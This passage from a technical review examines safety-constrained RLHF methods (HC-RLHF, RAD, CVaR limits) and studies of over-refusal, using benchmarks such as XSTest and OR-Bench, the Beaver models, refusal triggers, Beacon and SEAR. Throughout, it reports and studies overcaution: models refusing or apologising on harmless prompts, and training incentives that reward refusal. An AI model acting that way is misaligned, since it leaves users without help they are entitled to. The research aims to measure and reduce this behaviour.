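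HC-RLHF's training step discourages the worst responses more than its guarantee requires. To make passing the test more likely, it limits the average cost plus K times the standard deviation. K is about 0.5 with the published settings, if the batch is the 128 responses that four processors generate together. The ten costs then give 0.76, which is over a limit of zero. Lowering the worst cost slightly reduces this total more than four times as much as lowering one of the −8s by the same amount. Training can therefore reduce compensation even though the final test doesn't check for it.

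### Results for HC-RLHF

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, each using a resampled training set of 1,000 examples, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost exceeded zero. This is consistent with a failure rate below 10%, but a method that failed 7% of the time would still have a one-in-nine chance of producing the same result. Every model passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

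Another experiment used Llama 3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 held out for the test. Both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. Safe RLHF's ordinary multiplier may therefore fail to keep even the average within stricter limits, which is a different problem from compensation. However, the researchers trained each model only once per limit.

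GPT-4o-mini also compared HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's responses to 100 test prompts. For Llama, it preferred HC-RLHF's response on harmlessness in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%. On helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 30%. Results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The harmlessness and helpfulness judgements may not be independent, because *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* found that this judge's scores for the two were strongly correlated. HC-RLHF also used a different training algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the wins do not measure the effect of its safety constraint alone.

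### How these limits compare with a limit on every response

A limit on CVaR is easier to meet than the every-response constraint, which a language model can't satisfy exactly. It is still harder to optimise than an average limit, because mixing two acceptable models can produce an unacceptable one. For example, suppose the mean cost of the worst half of responses must be no more than zero. One model has a cost of 5 a quarter of the time and −5 otherwise, and another always has a cost of zero. Both have a CVaR of exactly zero, but an equal mixture has a CVaR of 1.25.

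Fixing η in the CVaR formula avoids this difficulty. For the worst fifth and η = −5, the limit becomes E[max(C + 5, 0)] ≤ 1, an ordinary average constraint on a rectified cost. A model that always refuses at a cost of −6 has a rectified cost of 0, below the limit of 1, so the multiplier can fall as well as rise. The developer can then search for the best η. Any η that satisfies the condition guarantees a CVaR of at most zero.

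Average limits can also be impossible to meet. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, meeting an average limit of −4.25 by choosing the best of 20 responses from Llama 3.2-3B required a multiplier of 1.7. A limit of −4.5 required 17.4, and no multiplier was enough for −5. A very large multiplier can therefore indicate that the limit is close to what the model can achieve.

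Methods that focus on the worst responses need more data than an average does for the same precision, because the worst tenth of a 128-response batch contains only about 13 responses. Testing the unsafe share is still practical. *Conformal Policy Control* gives the example of requiring that "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%", a limit that the ten-cost list would fail. No finite sample could show that the unsafe share was zero, but if all 4,000 held-out responses were safe, a developer could claim with 90% confidence that it was below about 0.06%.

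Focusing on the worst responses also makes the cost model's mistakes matter more. Suppose the response scored 10 is a harmless answer that should have scored −3. Correcting the score lowers the mean by 1.3 points but the mean of the worst fifth by 4.5. Unlike the every-response constraint, a CVaR limit can tolerate some false alarms if it is set above the strictest achievable value, because the pressure stops rising once the model meets the limit.

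HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without safe/unsafe labels, so a certificate that the average cost is at most zero has no clear meaning in terms of human safety judgements. RAD's description of its cost model also mentions only the comparison loss. However, adding the same amount to every cost does not affect RAD's training constraint, because the constraint subtracts one model's cost quantiles from the other's and the shift cancels. Errors that vary between prompts do not cancel. The shares of responses counted as safe in RAD's results also depend on where zero falls.

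Neither RAD nor HC-RLHF protects individual prompts the way an every-response limit is meant to. If a model always answers 97% of prompts safely and always answers the other 3% unsafely, 3% of its pooled responses are unsafe, the same as if each prompt had a 3% chance of an unsafe answer. Liu and colleagues' objective accounts for each prompt's worst responses, but it sets no minimum standard that every prompt must meet.

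To check such a standard after training, a developer would need to sample repeated responses to the same prompt. Showing with 90% confidence that a single prompt produces unsafe responses less than 5% of the time takes 45 responses, all of them safe. Testing 4,000 prompts this way would take 180,000 responses, and about one in ten prompts with an unsafe rate of exactly 5% would still pass.

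## What measurements of refusal show

Average limits on harm are thought to cause both unsafe answers to some prompts and needless refusals of others. Researchers have mostly measured the unsafe answers. Theory predicts the needless refusals because an average limit gives refusals a bonus, but Peng and colleagues did not test this prediction. Studies that count needless refusals find many, even in models trained without an average limit. Finding them in a model trained with an average limit therefore doesn't show that the limit caused them.

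### Counting refusals

Tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest has 250 such prompts, and OR-Bench is a larger test with a separate set of harder prompts.

A model's measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, refused or redirected 3.4% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It failed to answer 18.5% of the harmless requests in a test built around 15 kinds of harm.

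Measuring refusal also requires deciding which responses count as refusals. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 53 phrases. The list includes "illegal" and "unethical", so a correct answer to a question about the law could count as a refusal. This method also misses useless responses that contain none of the listed phrases.

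Other studies use a trained classifier or a language model to judge responses. Reflection AI had three people label each of 600 prompt-response pairs, and its language-model judge matched the majority label for 91.5% of them. The labelers agreed with each other less when they had to separate refusals from "pivots", which decline the request but help with something else. The judge counts a vague or partial response as an answer, so a model can score well on harmless prompts by answering them vaguely.

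A reward-model score can't replace these labels because its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 3 doesn't show whether the model answered. Averaging the scores also hides refusals, much as averaging costs hides unsafe answers. Suppose a model begins to refuse 20 of 100 harmless prompts, losing 2 points on each, but improves its answers to the other 80 by 0.6 points each. Its average reward rises by 0.08 points despite the new refusals.

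### Weak categories behind a good average

Tran and colleagues tested models released by the Safe RLHF and SACPO teams, all trained to limit average harm. They used 4,488 harmful prompts from the SALAD-Bench benchmark, covering 66 topics in 16 categories. Two classifiers, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, labeled the responses as safe or unsafe. To measure helpfulness, they used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to harmless AlpacaEval prompts with those of the starting model.

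| Model | Safe, mean of 16 categories (MD-Judge) | Safe, adult content (MD-Judge) | Safe, adult content (Llama Guard 3) | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 46.5% | 29.9% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Beaver-v1.0 | 85.4% | 53.9% | 76.5% | 59.7% |
| Beaver-v2.0 | 96.7% | 77.9% | 94.1% | 40.3% |
| Beaver-v3.0 | 95.5% | 62.3% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| SACPO | 91.6% | 55.9% | 78.9% | 68.2% |

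A good overall score can hide a weak category. When scored by MD-Judge, Beaver-v3.0 averaged 95.5% across the categories but scored only 62.3% on adult content.

Tran and colleagues attribute the weakness to some categories being harder to train than others, not to compensation. They found that the training data on adult content was neither scarce nor unusually poor. Alpaca-7B had also started out less safe in four other categories than in adult content. One was privacy, where the safety rate rose from 22.8% to 100% in Beaver-v3.0. But adult content isn't difficult for every model. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused or redirected 96.0% of harmful requests in this category, its best result, while Meta's Muse Glimmer had its worst result there, at 71.4%.

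Compensation could still contribute, with very safe answers about privacy offsetting unsafe ones about sex. A limit on every response would fix this only if the cost model gave the unsafe answers a positive cost. That is uncertain, since even the two outside judges' scores for Beaver-v3.0 differ by 30 points. The cost model used in training may have rated as safe many of the answers that MD-Judge rated unsafe.

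The win rates give some evidence about average limits and harmless prompts. Beaver-v1.0, which Dai and colleagues trained with an average limit of zero, was more helpful than its starting model. Beaver-v2.0 had a stricter limit of −3 and was less helpful, as the theory predicts. But Beaver-v3.0, with the same limit, recovered nearly all of the lost helpfulness while staying almost as safe. The training data also changed between rounds, so the stricter limit can't be the whole explanation. Win rates reflect the quality of answers as well as how often a model refuses.

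### A habit of apologising

Tran and colleagues then trained their own models with SACPO. Stronger safety training made adult content safer but often made the models less helpful on harmless prompts. To find out why, they gave the models strings of random tokens and measured how safety training had changed the score of each possible next token:

b_i = E[f_safe(x, y_{<i}) − f_ref(x, y_{<i})]

Here f_ref is the model's token scores before the softmax, taken before safety training, and f_safe is the same scores after safety training. The prompt x and the partial response y_{<i} are both random, and b_i is the average change in these scores at position i. The researchers used 500 random pairs and the first 20 positions.

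Safety training had raised the scores of words such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "Unfortunately" more than those of other words, even on nonsense input. Subtracting b_i from the scores as the model wrote its responses raised one model's win rate from 59% to 67% while keeping it about as safe. The correction improved the phrase-based compliance rate more than the win rate. Some responses no longer opened with an apology but were still unhelpful, and a phrase list misses this kind of over-refusal.

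This looks more like overgeneralisation than compensation. The model learns to begin with an apology when a prompt is harmful, then does the same for prompts unrelated to harm. A limit on every response also trains a model to refuse harmful prompts, so it could lead to the same overgeneralisation.

The refusal bonus may still contribute. SACPO's safety step learns from all harmlessness comparisons, including those in which both responses are safe and the more cautious one is preferred. Training that step only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response would show how much the other pairs matter. Tran and colleagues tried two other filters. Removing nearly 2,000 examples with responses that began with refusal phrases did not remove the bias. Removing 577 examples in which the preferred response looked much less safe than the other made the model safer but didn't improve the trade-off with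 helpfulness.

### Harmless words in harmful training prompts

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that when models learn to refuse harmful requests, they also learn to refuse the harmless parts of those requests, which the paper calls refusal triggers. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes an ordinary request for help making a video.

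To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o also produced three further versions of each one, less and less similar to the original. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses, giving a weight of 0.2 to harmful prompts with refusals and 0.8 to harmless prompts with helpful answers.

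Before this training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. Afterwards it refused 71.4% of them, but only 45.4% of the least similar versions. This gap supports the idea that the model refuses prompts because they resemble harmful training prompts. However, in a second experiment, Llama 2 refused the least similar versions less often even before the new training, at 3.2% compared with 22.2%. Part of the gap may therefore come from rewording that makes the prompts sound more innocent.

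The proposed remedy is to train on the rewritten prompts with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The results for Llama 3 include:

| Test | Before training | Trained with Alpaca examples | Trained with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusals, harmless JBench prompts | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
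| Refusals, school maths problems | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests answered, SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The rewritten prompts led to far fewer needless refusals than the Alpaca examples, but slightly more harmful answers. The model still refused 3.5 times as many hard OR-Bench prompts as before training, although the paper's text claims that refusals fell below their starting level. The Alpaca run is also a weak comparison. That model refused 96% of school maths problems, so it had learned little from its 22,000 ordinary instructions, and something other than refusal triggers may have gone wrong.

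These models learned from written examples, with no cost model, multiplier or average limit. Their over-refusal can't be due to safety compensation.

### Comparing responses within a group

Reinforcement learning can also cause over-refusal without an average limit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. With rewards r₁ to r_G for a group of G responses, the advantage of response i is

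A_i = (r_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

If every response in the group is unsafe and receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each response has probability p of being safe, a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For p = 1% and G = 8, this probability is only 7.7%. RePO has a similar weakness on prompts that the model almost always answers unsafely.

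Chen and colleagues propose a method called Beacon. On harmful prompts, it adds a written example of a safe response, so the model has something to learn from when all its own attempts are unsafe. It also trains mainly on the responses that differ most from each other within a group. On harmless prompts, it adds a KL penalty and uses the reward

min(safety, average of safety, usefulness and honesty)

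Suppose a refusal of a harmless question scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, while a good answer scores 0.9 on all three. A reward based on safety alone would favour the refusal, but Beacon's reward is 0.6 for the refusal and 0.9 for the answer. Once the safety score is above the average, each further point of safety adds only a third of a point to the reward, which reduces the refusal bonus but, unlike rectification, doesn't remove it.

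The researchers measured harmful responses on three benchmarks and used a classifier, WildGuard, to count refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts. In this table, the harmful rate is the mean of the rates on the three benchmarks.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, GRPO | Harmful, Beacon | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, GRPO | Over-refusal, Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
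| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

GRPO increased over-refusal most in the models where it reduced harm most. In the last model, refusals rose from 1 to 64 of the 250 XSTest prompts. Beacon made all four models safer than GRPO did, with almost no over-refusal, so reducing harm need not cause much over-refusal.

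Tests that left out parts of Beacon suggest that its low over-refusal comes from how it treats harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, over-refusal rose from 1.2% to 7.8% without the special reward, to 6.6% without the KL penalty, and to 14.4% without either. The overall safety error of 2.36% reported for the version without either is hard to interpret. In the main results, that figure is the average of XSTest over-refusal and the three harmful rates. Calculated that way, over-refusal of 14.4% alone would make it at least 3.6%.

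The summary score can also improve while over-refusal gets worse. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GRPO improved the score from 39.1% to 16.1% because the fall in harmful responses outweighed the 63 extra refusals.

### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning often only confirms a decision to refuse. Their remedy, SEAR, rewards a model for considering harmful interpretations of a harmful prompt while it reasons, and separately rewards it for a safe final answer:

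reward for reasoning z = min(H(z), 0.3)

reward for answer y = 1 − H(y)

H is the highest harm score a moderation classifier gives the text in any category. The cap of 0.3 removes the incentive to make the reasoning ever more harmful. On harmless prompts, the model receives a reward for helpfulness instead.

When Kim and Kumar added the rewards together and applied the total to the whole response, the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response prevented this.

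Kim and Kumar tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on harmful prompts disguised by two automated attacks, and on harmless prompts from three similar benchmarks, XSTest, Fortress and False-Reject. The model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance when trained with SEAR, and 0.892 when trained with a reward for safe answers alone. They averaged the weights of four training runs for each method, so the comparison depends less on a lucky run.

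The combined measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squared safety and compliance rates. It favours uneven results. A model that refuses everything would score 0.71, slightly more than the 0.70 for a model that reaches 70% on both. A score of 0.930 could come from any compliance rate between 85% and 100%, so the improvement in the score doesn't show how many needless refusals SEAR prevented.

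In the theory of average limits, the best policy can treat every prompt differently. SEAR addresses a problem this theory leaves out, which is that a real model may be unable to tell an innocent question from a dangerous one. Training such a model to refuse the dangerous question will also affect how it responds to the innocent one, whatever form the limit takes.

### Evidence from larger models

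If confusion between similar prompts causes over-refusal, a more capable model should refuse fewer harmless requests after the same training. Reflection AI found this when it trained a safety "teacher", a separate model that Beam later learned to imitate. Increasing the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and methods, nearly halved over-refusal (a relative reduction of 48.7%). The share of harmful requests that the teacher refused or redirected also fell by 3.1%, although Reflection AI doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The larger teacher was therefore slightly less safe, and some of the drop in over-refusal may reflect a general tendency to refuse less.

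The teacher's training also shows that removing the refusal bonus may not be enough. During reinforcement learning, a judge passed responses that answered harmless or permissible grey-area requests and responses that refused or pivoted on harmful ones, and failed all others. The model therefore earned no extra reward for being safer than necessary, and lost reward for each needless refusal.

Even so, this stage raised the rate at which the model refused harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, both in relative terms. When Beam then learned from this teacher and from another trained for general ability, most of the lost compliance returned. One possible cause of the loss is the training mix, which contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one.

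Requests in grey areas remain the hardest to handle. Beam answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of permissible requests on sensitive subjects. Some of the sensitive requests came up in conversations that also contained a harmful one, which may have made the model more cautious.

OpenAI takes a different approach to such cases in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Training penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards direct or indirect help. The model can therefore give a partial answer that leaves out dangerous details instead of refusing. The penalty resembles a rectified cost.

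OpenAI reports in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that safe-completion training made models safer on dual-use prompts (those with both harmless and harmful uses), made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. The evidence includes controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, though those two models differ in more than their safety training. The paper compares safe-completion training with training to refuse, not with training that limits average harm.

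Refusal counts can be misleading for models that give partial answers. Reflection AI's scoring, for instance, marks any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer leaves out everything dangerous. Tests of partial answers need separate labels for safety and usefulness.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same model once with an average limit and once with a per-prompt limit, then compares refusals at equal safety. A researcher could run this comparison by training one model with Safe RLHF and another with the rectified cost {C}+ in place of the cost C, keeping the starting model, training prompts, reward and cost models, reward scaling, KL weight and learning rate the same. A third version would keep the ordinary cost but never lower the multiplier, to test whether a penalty that can only grow might change refusals even without rectification.

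The training prompts should include many harmless questions, since the predicted bonus acts on them directly. Before training, the researcher could use the cost model to score a good answer and a refusal for each. The theory predicts more needless refusals under the average limit if refusals score much lower than good answers that are already safe, and possibly more under the rectified version if good answers often score above zero.

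The researcher would then need to train each version at several strengths, varying the threshold for the average limit and the cap on λ for the rectified one. The researcher would compare models that give the same share of unsafe responses to new harmful prompts, as measured by a judge not used in training. Without this matching, a run could score better simply because it reduced harm less, as Chen and colleagues' GRPO results suggest.

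The final step is to count refusals on harmless prompts that were not used in training, both ordinary ones and ones that look dangerous. Detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 15% with 80% probability takes roughly 900 prompts per model. XSTest alone is too small, because its 250 harmless prompts would be enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. Each version would also need several training runs, because refusal rates may vary from run to run.

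If the average limit caused more refusals than per-prompt limits at equal safety, especially on questions where the cost model most favours refusing, that would be strong evidence for the predicted bonus. If the refusal rates were the same, the refusals would more likely be caused by refusal triggers and the model's difficulty in telling similar prompts apart.
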